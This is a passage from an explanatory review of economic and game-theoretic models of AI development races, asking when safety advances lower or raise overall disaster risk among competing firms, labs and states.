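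The other two depend on which firm gets the technique. One is to improve only the leader's safety. If one of the two firms in the share contest can cut its κ from 1 point to a quarter of a point, it goes to the limit of 80 while its rival goes only to 40, and the chance that the race ends safely rises from 67% to 73%. The other is to help the laggard once the leader is at the limit. If the rival then gets the same technique, it also goes to 80, but its safety still rises from 60% to 80%, and the chance that the race ends safely rises from 73% to 80%. A weaker technique that only halved the rival's κ would leave that chance at about 73%, because the rival would use most of the gain to catch up.

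### When firms also pay for computing power

Risk is the only cost of performance in these examples, whereas AI developers also spend heavily on computing power, or compute. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model firms that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. If a firm uses Xp units for performance and Xs for safety, it gets

p = B × Xp^β  and  s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

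In this model, s is the odds that a firm does not cause a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure the productivity of the firm's safety work and performance work, and α and β measure how quickly each kind of work benefits from more compute. θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. A firm's chance of winning is its share of total performance. In the main version, any firm can cause a disaster, including one that loses the race.

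Jensen and colleagues found the equilibria with a program that repeatedly calculates each firm's best response to the others' latest choices until no firm wants to switch. The researchers checked their conclusions at many combinations of parameters but did not prove them.

For identical firms, they found that cheaper compute increases safety when θ is below α/β and reduces it when θ is above α/β. For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and a lower price leads firms to use four times as much compute for both safety and performance, performance doubles. The odds of avoiding disaster also double if θ is 0, stay the same if θ is 1, and halve if θ is 2. When θ is 2, a firm can stay as safe as before only by shifting compute from performance to safety, which would hurt its chance of winning. It is uncertain which case applies to AI. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence that safety improves with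 compute, but say there is far less research on how compute affects safety than on how it affects performance.

Cheaper compute helps both performance and safety work, whereas a better safety technique raises only A. The paper doesn't report the effect of raising A for every firm, but it follows from the paper's equations. For two identical firms, a higher A always raises equilibrium safety if α is at most 0.5 and θ is not negative. A better safety technique can therefore reduce risk even where cheaper compute would increase it.

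But the gain is smaller than it would be if the firms kept their budgets the same. Suppose α, β and θ are all 0.5, and the firms lose only the prize if there is a disaster. Suppose also that each firm starts with an 80% chance of not causing a disaster, so the chance that neither causes one is 64%. If A doubled and the budgets stayed the same, that chance would rise to 79%. Instead, each firm cuts its safety compute by 23% and increases its performance compute by 28%, so the chance rises only to 75%. The firms' response offsets about a quarter of the gain. Part of the offset comes from the firms doing less safety work, and the rest from higher performance.

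The offset is partial mainly because extra performance costs money. Even if a technique removed all the risk, neither of these firms would spend more than an eighth of the prize on performance compute, because spending more wouldn't raise its chance of winning enough to justify the cost. The cost of compute therefore acts as a soft limit on performance. If compute gets cheaper as safety techniques improve, this limit rises and firms can compensate more.

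Jensen and colleagues also studied compute subsidies for a single firm, which can use them for safety or performance. A very large subsidy can make a disaster extremely unlikely, because the other firms can barely compete and the favoured firm can concentrate on safety. This assumes that the prize for winning is fixed. If greater performance is valuable in itself, the favoured firm has a reason to keep improving it. A small subsidy can increase the risk by leading rivals to put less into safety to catch up.

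When one firm is better at producing performance, the best firm to subsidise depends on θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. If θ is high, subsidising the stronger firm is safer than subsidising the weaker one, because it relieves the pressure on the likely winner. If θ is even higher, it is safest to subsidise nobody. If θ is low and any firm can cause the disaster, subsidising the stronger firm is worse, because the weaker one responds by neglecting safety.

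Favouring the more cautious firm doesn't reliably help either. Subsidising it is the better choice if only the winner can cause a disaster and the cautious firm's rival thinks safety is trivially easy. When the two firms' beliefs are closer, the subsidy may do more harm by provoking the rival than good by helping the cautious firm. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's summary of the paper, suggests that discounts for firms that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than simply changing prices.

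### Why the models disagree

The disagreement between Armstrong's model and the safety-performance tradeoff model doesn't come from different views of how competitive or rational firms are. Armstrong's race gives the pessimistic answer too if the technique works differently. Keep the same teams, enmity and lead, but let a team with safety s add (1 − s)/κ to its capability, as in the tradeoff example. The second team can now make up a lead of Δ by giving up only κΔ of safety, and the leader's safety becomes

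s = κ × Δ/e

With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 20% when κ = 1. A technique that halves κ reduces the leader's safety to 10%, whereas a technique that halves t in the original race doubles it to 40%.

Both techniques let a team go faster at a given level of safety. Lowering t helps the most careful team most and does nothing for a team that takes no precautions, while lowering κ helps the least careful team most and does nothing for a perfectly safe one. A team that gives up a unit of safety gains t in speed in the first case, so the gain shrinks as the technique improves. In the second case it gains 1/κ, so the gain grows as the technique improves.

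AI developers could use both kinds of technique. Faster safety testing resembles a lower t. If a company can run its pre-release tests in one month instead of three, a rival that was going to skip the tests gains nothing from the change, and skipping them now saves it only one month. A better way to stop an AI agent from taking harmful actions resembles a lower κ. Each company can give its agents more freedom at the same risk, and a company willing to accept more risk can give them even more freedom.

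Jensen and colleagues similarly distinguish performance that comes from investment, which they model, from performance that comes from how a firm chooses to use a system. A carmaker, for example, can limit its self-driving system to motorways or also allow it on city streets. Jensen and colleagues expect a safety tax in such cases, because a car that drives in more places is harder to keep equally safe. A safety improvement may then lead the carmaker to allow the system on city streets.

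At the performance limit, the second kind of technique can act more like the first. In Armstrong's race, a team that takes no precautions already goes as fast as its capability allows, so a safety technique can't make it any faster. In the tradeoff model, firms are in that position only at the limit. Trammell expected the same reversal for a single developer, with safety work helping ambitious systems more at first and cautious ones more near the limit. Among rivals, the reversal also depends on every firm reaching the limit. If the leader has reached it but the laggard has not, a modest improvement in the laggard's safety may do little except make the race closer.

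## Theory: rival states deciding when to deploy

Firms in the tradeoff model choose how far to push a system, but they can't wait until they understand it better. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford and colleagues, models rival states that can wait before deploying a dangerous new military technology. In this model, a safety improvement can make a disaster more likely by leading both states to stop holding back, and this happens more easily between moderate rivals than between bitter enemies. The 2022 draft is labeled "preliminary". Robert Trager's page on the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative site, which lists his publications up to April 2026, includes no later version.

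### How the race works

Two states compete to be the first to use a technology successfully, for example a swarm of autonomous drones or a new cyberweapon. Success brings a decisive military or political advantage and ends the race. Each state has a knowledge level of 1, 2 or 3, which its rival can see.

In each period, both states simultaneously choose whether to wait or to deploy a version of the technology. The version's capability can't exceed the state's knowledge level. A state at level 2 can deploy fully (capability 2) or partially (capability 1). A state at level 1 can only wait or deploy fully. A state at level 3 has mastered the technology and cannot cause a disaster.

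Below level 3, the risk of disaster depends on the gap between what a state knows and what it deploys. Full deployment leaves no gap and carries a risk of δ₀. Partial deployment carries a smaller risk, δ₁, because the state understands the weaker version better. A deployment can also fail harmlessly, which is less likely with a more capable version. If the deployment neither fails nor causes a disaster, the state wins.

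The state with the more capable version goes first. Its rival gets a turn only if that deployment fails without causing a disaster. If both deploy at the same capability, the order is random. When a period ends with no winner and no disaster, each state has a fixed chance of moving up one knowledge level, and both choose again.

Without a disaster, the winner receives 0 and the loser −e. If there is a disaster, both receive −1. These are Armstrong's payoffs minus 1, so e is the same measure of enmity, and here it is always below 1.

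Stafford and colleagues' main charts use these values:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Risk of disaster from full deployment (δ₀) | varies between 5% and 50% |
| Risk of disaster from partial deployment (δ₁) | 5% |
| Chance that capability 1 fails harmlessly | 50% |
| Chance that capability 2 fails harmlessly | 5% |
| Chance of moving up a level each period | 25% |
| Enmity (e) | 0.3 or 0.6 |

The model often has more than one equilibrium. Stafford and colleagues always report the one with the lowest overall risk, meaning the probability that the race eventually ends in disaster. Their results therefore describe states that coordinate on the safest behaviour their incentives allow.

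### Two evenly matched states

The charts cover a race between a leader and a laggard, but the mechanism is easier to follow when both states are at level 2. Suppose that enmity is 0.3 and both states deploy partially. The state that goes first has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, a 45% chance of winning and a 50% chance of failing harmlessly, in which case the other state faces the same odds. The chance of disaster in one period is therefore 5% + 50% × 5% = 7.5%.

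There is a 25% chance that both fail. The states then face the same choice again unless at least one has reached level 3, and the chance that neither has is 0.75 × 0.75 = 56%. Adding up all the periods gives

overall risk = 0.075 / (1 − 0.25 × 0.5625) = 8.7%

Each state's expected loss is 0.224, of which 0.087 comes from the disaster and 0.137 from the even chance of losing a race that ends safely.

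Suppose one state deploys fully while its rival still deploys partially. The full deployer goes first, and its deployment fails harmlessly only 5% of the time, so it nearly always settles the race at once. Its expected loss is δ₀ plus about 0.014 for the rare cases in which the rival gets a turn. This is less than 0.224 whenever δ₀ is below 21%, so restraint holds only above that threshold.

Once restraint breaks down, both states deploy fully, and the overall risk is about 1.05 times δ₀. So a safety technique that cuts δ₀ from 22% to 20% raises the overall risk from 8.7% to 21%. Further improvements lower the risk, but δ₀ has to fall below about 8.3% before the race is safer than it was under restraint.

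The technique has no direct benefit in this example, because neither state was deploying fully when the technique arrived. All of the change in risk comes from behaviour, and the formula for the offset would divide by zero. Trammell's company takes more risk because the extra capability is worth it, but these states harm themselves, and each one's expected loss rises from 0.22 to 0.33. Both would prefer that nobody had found the technique, but once its rival is ready to deploy fully, each state would do worse by holding back alone.

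A technique that also makes partial deployment safer has some direct benefit, but this may not be enough to preserve restraint. If it cuts both risks by about a tenth, from 22% to 20% and from 5% to 4.5%, restraint still breaks down, because the threshold falls only to about 20.3%. If it cuts the risk of partial deployment to 3%, the threshold falls to about 18% and the states continue to deploy partially. The overall risk then falls from 8.7% to 5.2%. For restraint to hold, the risk of the cautious option has to fall by a much larger proportion than the risk of the reckless one.

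Stafford and colleagues prove that tied states follow this pattern under fairly broad conditions. Partial deployment must be safe enough, and the chance that capability 1 fails harmlessly must lie in a middle range. As long as both states deploy fully, a safer technology lowers the overall risk. But if the technology becomes dangerous enough, δ₀ reaches a threshold where a less dangerous equilibrium appears, and the overall risk drops to a constant level. Improving the technology back across that threshold therefore makes the risk jump.

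### When one state is ahead

In the charts, one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. The researchers calculated many such cases numerically and found the same rise and fall in risk, though they have no general proof for them.

With enmity at 0.3, both states always deploy fully if δ₀ is below about 17%. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard waits while the leader deploys partially, but both would deploy fully if the laggard caught up. Above about 20%, neither deploys while one is ahead, and both deploy partially if they are tied. Solving the model's equations puts this upper threshold at 21%.

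The leader's behaviour changes at the upper switch because the consequences of a tie change, even though the risk of partial deployment is 5% on both sides of the switch. The leader tries to win before the laggard catches up if it expects both states to deploy fully in a tie. If it expects both to be careful, it can wait, and it may master the technology before anyone takes a risk.

In the equations, the overall risk is 3.7% above the upper switch, between 9% and 10% in the middle range, and about 18% just below the lower switch. Safety improvements therefore raise the overall risk twice, first by making the leader less patient and then by bringing the laggard into the race. In this case the risk never returns to 3.7%, and it would still exceed 5% even if full deployment became almost as safe as partial deployment, with δ₀ just above 5%.

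With enmity at 0.6, the switches move to about 31% and 34%, and the peak risk rises to about 33%. The leader still deploys partially when δ₀ is above 34%, so the lowest risk in that range is about 8%.

The table gives the overall risk in the safest equilibrium, for tied states and for a race with a leader and a laggard.

| Risk from full deployment (δ₀) | Tied, e = 0.3 | Tied, e = 0.6 | One ahead, e = 0.3 | One ahead, e = 0.6 |
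|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 9% | 9% | 4% | 8% |
| 32% | 9% | 34% | 4% | 11% |
| 25% | 9% | 26% | 4% | 27% |
| 22% | 9% | 23% | 4% | 24% |
| 20% | 21% | 21% | 10% | 21% |
| 15% | 16% | 16% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 11% | 11% | 11% | 11% |
| 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% | 7% |

### Why safety advances help enemies more reliably

In every row of the table, the risk is at least as high with enmity at 0.6 as with enmity at 0.3. Stafford and colleagues find that, throughout their model, more enmity either raises the risk of disaster or leaves it unchanged. Yet a safety advance is more likely to reduce the risk when enmity is high.

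The reason is that enemies often deploy without restraint already, so a safer technique can't make them less careful. For tied states with an enmity of 0.6, a technique that cuts δ₀ from 32% to 20% lowers the overall risk from 34% to 21%, because both states were already deploying fully and keep the whole benefit. At an enmity of 0.3, the same technique leads both states to give up their restraint and deploy fully, and the risk rises from 9% to 21%.

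For tied states with these parameters, the threshold for restraint rises by about 4 percentage points with each additional 0.1 of enmity, from 21% at an enmity of 0.3 to about 34% at 0.6 and about 46% at 0.9.

Very mild rivals have the most to lose from safer techniques. At an enmity of 0.15, as long as δ₀ is above about 7%, two tied states both wait until one of them has mastered the technology, so the race carries no risk. If δ₀ falls below that level, both deploy fully and the overall risk jumps from zero to about 7.5%. After that, only perfect safety would bring the risk back to zero.

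Safer technology can also increase the risk between bitter enemies. If δ₀ starts at 35%, even states with an enmity of 0.6 show restraint, and a cut to 32% raises their overall risk from 9% to 34%. This increase is larger than the one for moderate rivals and comes sooner as the technology improves. A safety researcher would need to know whether the states are already deploying the riskiest version, and high enmity only suggests that they might be.

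In the tradeoff model's share contest, firms below the performance limit fully offset the benefit of safer techniques, whatever their level of enmity. States that can wait or deploy partially have a safer option, and their enmity determines when they abandon it.

### The frustrated laggard

A state that is slightly behind may be more reckless than one that is level with its rival. Stafford and colleagues compare the two states to runners near the end of a race. A runner who is far behind gives up, and one who is level has a reasonable chance of winning honestly, but one who is slightly behind may see cutting a corner as the only way to win.

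They chart this case with slower progress, giving each state a 1% chance of moving up each period. Full deployment carries an 11% risk of disaster, and partial deployment a 1% risk. Deployment at capability 2 fails harmlessly 75% of the time. If that figure were 86% at capability 1, a laggard that fully deployed there would have an 11% chance of causing a disaster and only a 3% chance of winning.

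At an enmity of 0.9, the laggard takes the gamble anyway. It expects to lose if it waits, and for it a disaster would be only 0.1 worse than losing, while victory would be 0.9 better. The expected gain from gambling, 3% × 0.9 = 0.027, is therefore larger than the expected loss, 11% × 0.1 = 0.011. The overall risk is about 41%. If the laggard caught up, both states would deploy partially, and the risk would be about 7%.

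At an enmity of 0.7 the same gamble isn't worthwhile, so the laggard waits and the overall risk is about 7% whether or not the states are level. But if a safety technique cuts the risk of full deployment from 11% to 8%, and so raises the laggard's chance of winning from 3% to 6%, the laggard starts to deploy. The overall risk then rises to about 31%, although the leader's behaviour hasn't changed.

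Stafford and colleagues prove that, for suitable values of the other parameters, a gap is more dangerous than a tie only when enmity and the effectiveness of the laggard's technology are both high enough. A very weak laggard has too little chance of winning to gamble, however hostile it is. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, which gives some support to the general idea that being behind encourages gambling. Helping a laggard to catch up can still backfire, because a state that was too weak to compete may become strong enough to gamble before it catches up.

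### How much depends on the assumptions

Broadly the same results hold when several features of the model change. In one variation, a disaster harms only the state that causes it. A state then no longer needs to win quickly to protect itself from its rival's mistakes, but the wish to avoid losing is enough to produce the same pattern. In another, the third knowledge level is no longer perfectly safe, and overall risk still rises and then falls as full deployment becomes more dangerous. The results also hold with more states, although with three states the safest race sometimes has two leaders and one laggard.

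Other assumptions matter more, starting with the choice of the lowest-risk equilibrium. In the tied example, full deployment by both states is also an equilibrium, even when δ₀ is well above 21%. If a state expects its rival to deploy fully, holding back would let the rival go first and almost always settle the race. At a δ₀ of 25% and an enmity of 0.3, the overall risk is 9% if each state trusts the other to hold back and 26% if neither does.

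Two states that have failed to coordinate are already deploying fully, so making full deployment safer reduces the overall risk at every step. Risk compensation is therefore a problem for rivals that have achieved some mutual restraint. Stafford and colleagues found that the best and worst equilibria differ most when the temptation to cut corners is moderate. This is also when a safety improvement is most likely to move rivals from one equilibrium to the other.

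Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, is much more pessimistic about restraint. Tan models two players deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence, with nearly all the benefits going to the first. A catastrophe would hurt both equally, whoever caused it, so this harm cancels out when a player compares going first with going second. A worse catastrophe therefore would not delay deployment. In Stafford's model, a worse disaster would favor restraint, because enmity measures the harm of losing relative to the harm of a disaster. Doubling the harm of a disaster would reduce an enmity of 0.6 to 0.3, and tied states facing a δ₀ of 25% could return to restraint.

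The difference comes largely from what each player expects of the other. Tan studies a race already under way, in which a player assumes its rival will press ahead, while a state in Stafford's model may believe its rival will wait if it waits too. Under Tan's assumption, the players aren't holding back, so a safety technique can do little to erode restraint. That assumption fits better when states can't observe or influence each other.

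The states in Stafford's model observe each other perfectly. Emery-Xu, Trager and colleagues consider this unlikely in a real race, noting that the Manhattan Project and the Soviet biological weapons programme both operated in great secrecy. A state that can't see how much its rival knows can't tell whether a tie has begun or whether the rival is close to mastery, and those facts determine when restraint is worthwhile.

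In the model, the states also know the exact risk of every deployment. Small errors in their estimates could matter a great deal near the threshold. Suppose a technique cuts δ₀ from 30% to 25%, but two tied states with an enmity of 0.3 believe it is now 20%. If they had known it was 25%, they would have continued to deploy partially, at an overall risk of 9%. Instead both deploy fully, and the overall risk is 26%.

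The jumps are probably this large partly because states have so few options. A state at level 2 can stop at capability 1 or go all the way to capability 2, so it can't respond to a slightly safer technology by becoming slightly less cautious. With a finer scale, caution might decline gradually, and a small improvement in safety would have a small effect. The effect could still go in the same direction, but the rise from 8.7% to 21% isn't a reliable estimate of what a modest safety advance would do. Similarly, Stafford and colleagues don't think a laggard must draw exactly level before it becomes more careful.

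The model also makes special assumptions about how the race ends. A laggard can win in any period, and once it gets its turn, the leader's advantage doesn't reduce the chance that a given deployment succeeds. In some real races, a laggard gives up when it falls too far behind. The researchers expect corner-cutting in such a race to be worst near the point where one side would drop out, because a small performance gain is worth the most then.

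In the model, research also proceeds at a fixed speed and costs nothing. States therefore can't respond to a safety technique by hiring more scientists, and they have no reason to deploy early just to stop spending on the race. Stafford and colleagues think research costs would rarely be high enough to cause early deployment, since states can't easily turn most of their resources into faster research. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* describes newer models in which competitors instead choose how fast to advance, so a safety gain can affect the pace of development long before anyone decides whether to deploy.

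## Theory: rivals choosing how fast to develop

A developer that slows down gives safety research more time to make progress before its systems become dangerous. Finished safety research can weaken the case for slowing down because it needs no extra time, while better research methods can strengthen that case because researchers learn more in each month of delay. The models of firms and states deciding what to deploy can't separate these effects, because research in them either takes no time or proceeds at a fixed pace. In several models from 2025 and 2026, speed or timing is the main choice.

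### The value of a month

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, builds the most detailed of these models in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026). Three AI labs go through a "takeoff period", which starts when an AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when one surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power goes to capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest.

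Capability, F, rises from 0 at the start of the takeoff to 1 at the end. At each moment, a catastrophe arrives at the rate

λ = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

h(F) is the danger of having a system of capability F in use, and this danger builds up month by month. The second term is the danger of training a stronger system whose properties are still unknown, and it grows with the speed of progress, dF/dt. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both dangers. With 5% of computing power going to safety, S grows by 0.086 a month. A year of safety research at that rate cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would otherwise be.

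Adding up λ over the whole takeoff gives the total hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). Delay lowers H because the labs reach each capability level with more safety knowledge, but it also raises H because they spend longer there, exposed to the danger h(F). Gan calls the net reduction in H from one more month of delay the value of a month. When labs put half their computing power into capability research, the value of a month is 8.3%, so another month would lower H by 0.083 and cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

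### Why the contest drives speed

A lab that arrives early has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. In the main version of the model, each month of head start raises a lab's odds against a rival by about 8%, and a year multiplies them by 2.5. A catastrophe caused by any lab wipes out the value of all of them. Racing labs slow down only until the value of a month equals

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

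where N is the number of labs, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a head start improves a lab's odds, and π is the prize's share of the industry's final value. With N = 3, r = 0.25%, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, this hurdle is about 8.3% a month.

Impatience accounts for 0.25 points of the hurdle. Another 0.5 points arise because a lab that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest. If a rule set the same research share for every lab, no lab would gain or lose a head start, and the industry would keep slowing down until the value of a month fell to 0.25%.

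| Case | Computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs, with speed not affecting who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These numbers describe a scenario and aren't estimates. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose κ so that the labs would put half their computing power into capability research. The model therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be for labs to race this fast, not that they will. The common rule's 0.06% isn't a recommendation either, because the calculation leaves out the labs' income from customers and the public's benefits from better AI.

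How much of the extra risk comes from the contest depends on which cause is removed first. Making speed irrelevant to who wins closes 91% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule, but only 39% of that gap if each lab already has to count all the hazard that its own research adds. The contest and the undercounting of hazard multiply each other, because a lab that counts a third of the hazard responds three times as strongly to any private gain from speed. In a milder scenario, where racing carries a 25% risk, the common rule still cuts the risk to about 4%.

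Gan finds that labs would also slow to the pace a common rule would set if each one published all its capability findings immediately, because then no lab could get ahead. In practice, labs publish after a delay and keep some research private, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish.

### What more safety research does

Gan also raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%. When the labs race, this lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75.0% to 53.6%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the probability is 4.1%. The racing labs respond to the extra safety work by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of their computing power, the most the safety requirement allows.

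By the paper's equations, the risk would have been about 46% if capability research had stayed at 50%. The direct benefit of more safety work is therefore about 29 percentage points, but the labs lose nearly 8 of them, or roughly a quarter, by going faster. They still face a risk 13 times as high as they would under the common rule, because more safety work does not weaken the competition between them.

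### Safety in hand and safety learned over time

The hazard equation lets us distinguish the safety knowledge labs already have from the rate at which they learn more. The next three paragraphs derive a result from the model that Gan does not report.

Suppose outside researchers give every lab a finished body of safety knowledge, S₀, at the start of the takeoff. This multiplies the hazard at every later moment by e^(−S₀). It doesn't change how quickly a given amount of research produces new capabilities, so it multiplies the value of a month by the same factor. The racing hurdle has no safety term, so it stays at 8.3%. A month of delay therefore prevents less hazard but lowers a lab's chance at the prize by just as much as before, so labs have more reason to race.

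An S₀ of 0.69, equal to about eight months of the labs' own safety research, halves the hazard. At the old speed, this would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 50%. But the value of a month would fall to about 4%, well below the hurdle, so the labs would raise capability research to the maximum of 95%. They would finish in 14.6 months, with a 57% probability of catastrophe. Going faster would therefore offset a little over a quarter of the reduction in risk. The offset is limited because the labs soon run out of computing power to move into research, and even nearly doubling the research share saves only 3.4 months.

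The rate of learning works differently. Imagine that all the danger comes in a single step, T months from now, and that safety knowledge grows by σ a month until then. If the hazard would be A with no safety knowledge at all, it is A × e^(−S₀ − σT), and the value of a month is

σ × A × e^(−S₀ − σT)

Knowledge in hand, S₀, can only lower the value of a month of waiting. With a higher σ, each month removes a larger share of the remaining hazard, but there is less hazard left to remove. The value of a month therefore rises with σ until σ reaches 1/T, and then falls. With 12 months to go, it peaks when σ is about 0.083 a month.

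Gan's full model follows the same pattern. With no safety learning, delay only prolongs the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs down. As learning gets faster, the value of waiting first rises and then falls. The table shows how racing labs respond.

| Rate of safety learning (main version = 1) | Risk if capability research stayed at 50% | Research share racing labs choose | Risk when they race |
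|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 86% | 95% | 89% |
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 | 32% | 95% | 44% |

From the first row to the second, learning gets faster and the labs slow down, so the risk falls from 89% to 75%. If they had kept research at 95%, it would have fallen only to 81%. Their response therefore nearly doubles the direct benefit, which makes the offset about −0.8. In the rows below, the labs speed up as learning improves, which by Gan's calculation cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain.

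When academics finish a method for detecting deceptive AI systems and give it to every lab, they add to what labs already know, whereas better tools for safety researchers speed up learning. Many real advances do both, and nobody has measured where AI labs sit on the curve. The main version of the model is already close to the peak for racing labs, so it gives little reason to expect that even faster learning would slow them down. It does suggest that a field where safety research is making very little progress has the most to gain from faster learning, because labs there have no reason to wait.

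### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for each company to have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties, and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

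Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race in his model. Every lab can still choose its research share, and the accord does not change the gain from arriving first, so the hurdle stays at 8.3%. The audits could still lower risk by getting companies to do more safety research or to do it more productively. The earlier results give a rough idea of the benefit. Even a fivefold increase in every lab's safety share leaves the risk at 53.6%, and labs offset about a quarter to a third of a gain in productivity.

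A pledge to go slower wouldn't do much better unless it bound every lab. If one lab cut its research share to the common-rule level, its two rivals would slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk would fall to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule achieves.

Part of this conclusion follows from how the model is built. A bad audit might lead a company to postpone a release, which would limit its speed even though the accord doesn't mention speed. The model has no such delays, and Gan says the model can't show how well the monitoring would work. Each lab in the model also picks one research share and keeps it, whereas companies might respond to their rivals' behaviour over time.

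### Racing toward a rising safety threshold

Firms that can respond to each other may hold back without any outside rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can each change their speed, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed), at any time. A safety threshold rises at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. A disaster that would end both firms' profits can happen only while at least one firm's capability is above the threshold. It then arrives at a rate λ, which may grow with the distance above the threshold.

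A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability advances at full speed, and shrink at a smaller rate β as its rival's does. When both race, their profits grow at α − β. When both pace themselves, staying exactly at the threshold, profits grow at only g times that rate. In the simplest case, where λ is the same at any distance above the threshold, racing together therefore beats pacing together if

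λ < (1 − g)(α − β)

Below this cutoff, steady pacing can't last, because either firm would do better by racing forever. Racing can't last above a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α. This is the growth a firm gives up by slowing to the speed of the threshold when its rival races regardless, and the firm will slow down for a while if the hazard is greater than this loss. Between the two cutoffs, the firms may race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other.

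Fudenberg and Koh show that a higher hazard favours pacing, so a technique that lowers the hazard favours racing. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. At a hazard of 0.9, the firms can pace indefinitely at no risk. If a technique makes it less dangerous to be above the threshold, cutting the hazard to 0.4, pacing breaks down. Once both firms race, the chance of disaster is 33% in each unit of time, and disaster is certain in the long run. As with the tied states that abandon partial deployment, the technique has no direct benefit, because nobody was above the threshold when it arrived.

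Faster safety progress has the opposite effect. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.75, the cutoffs fall to 0.25 and 0.5, and firms facing a hazard of 0.4 can pace again. The threshold now rises at three quarters of full speed, so the firms give up less growth by staying with it. But when the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can.

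A one-off jump in the threshold is a third kind of improvement. The paper doesn't study it separately, but neither cutoff depends on the threshold's level, so a jump leaves both unchanged. Firms that were pacing race up to the new threshold and stop there, still at no risk. For firms that were racing from the old threshold, a jump of 1 gives two units of time without risk when g is 0.5, and then the danger returns. The jump may do more for firms already too far above the threshold to think pausing worthwhile, because it can bring the threshold close enough for them to wait until safety catches up.

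This last case depends on firms seeing each other's progress. In another version of the model, a rival sees a firm's new capability only when the firm deploys it, after a fixed lag, so a firm that secretly starts to race can build a lead before its rival responds. With the numbers above, a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, firms can sustain pacing with lags of up to 0.61 units of time. If a safety technique cuts the hazard to 0.7, that limit falls to 0.20. A safety gain can make pacing more fragile before it makes pacing impossible, and a longer lag makes this worse. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who track unreleased models could shorten the lag. The White House Accord asks for outside evaluators but, as Gan notes, does not require companies to publish the results.

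The model probably exaggerates how much firms gain from racing forever, because profits in it grow exponentially with capability and never level off. Firms in the model also lose only their profits in a disaster. If they cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

### The number of firms

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask how the number of competitors affects a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely but delays arrival. If more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, and the risk of disaster rises.

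When there are more than a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well race and hope to win.

Gan's model gives a similar result, though each new lab brings its own computing power instead of taking a share of a fixed pool. Two labs each put 11% of their computing power into capability research and face a 53% risk. With three labs, the share is 50% and the risk is 75%, and with four, they are 95% and 81%. These figures are for the case where adding a lab doesn't by itself add to the hazard. If each lab brings its own fixed hazard, the share going to capability research can fall as labs join, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated.

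Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' results concern the number of firms and their resources. They don't directly cover better safety techniques, but the finding about resources offers a hint. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the number of firms is above or below the critical number. According to UChicago Harris, firms with few competitors may put enough of the extra resources into safety to lower the risk. A technique that let firms reach the same level of safety with fewer people and chips would also free up resources, so it might similarly help more when there are few firms. The comparison is imperfect because such a technique would reduce the resources needed for safety relative to speed, while extra resources would let firms do more of both.

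The two models also differ on how rivals respond to one firm's restraint. UChicago Harris reports that if a firm can credibly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's model, rivals respond to a small step toward restraint by slowing down if the prize is large compared with what a lab keeps when it loses, and by speeding up if it is small. In the main version of the model, they hardly respond to such a step.

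### When the shared disaster drops out

Tan's model, first posted in December 2025, is the one in which the harm from a shared disaster cancels out of the decision to deploy. A simplified calculation shows what a safety technique can still change. Let p be the probability of disaster, D the harm it does to each player, W the value of going first and L the value of going second. If one of the two players is going to deploy in any case, their expected payoffs are

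first: (1 − p)W − pD    second: (1 − p)L − pD

The difference is (1 − p)(W − L), which depends on p but not on D.

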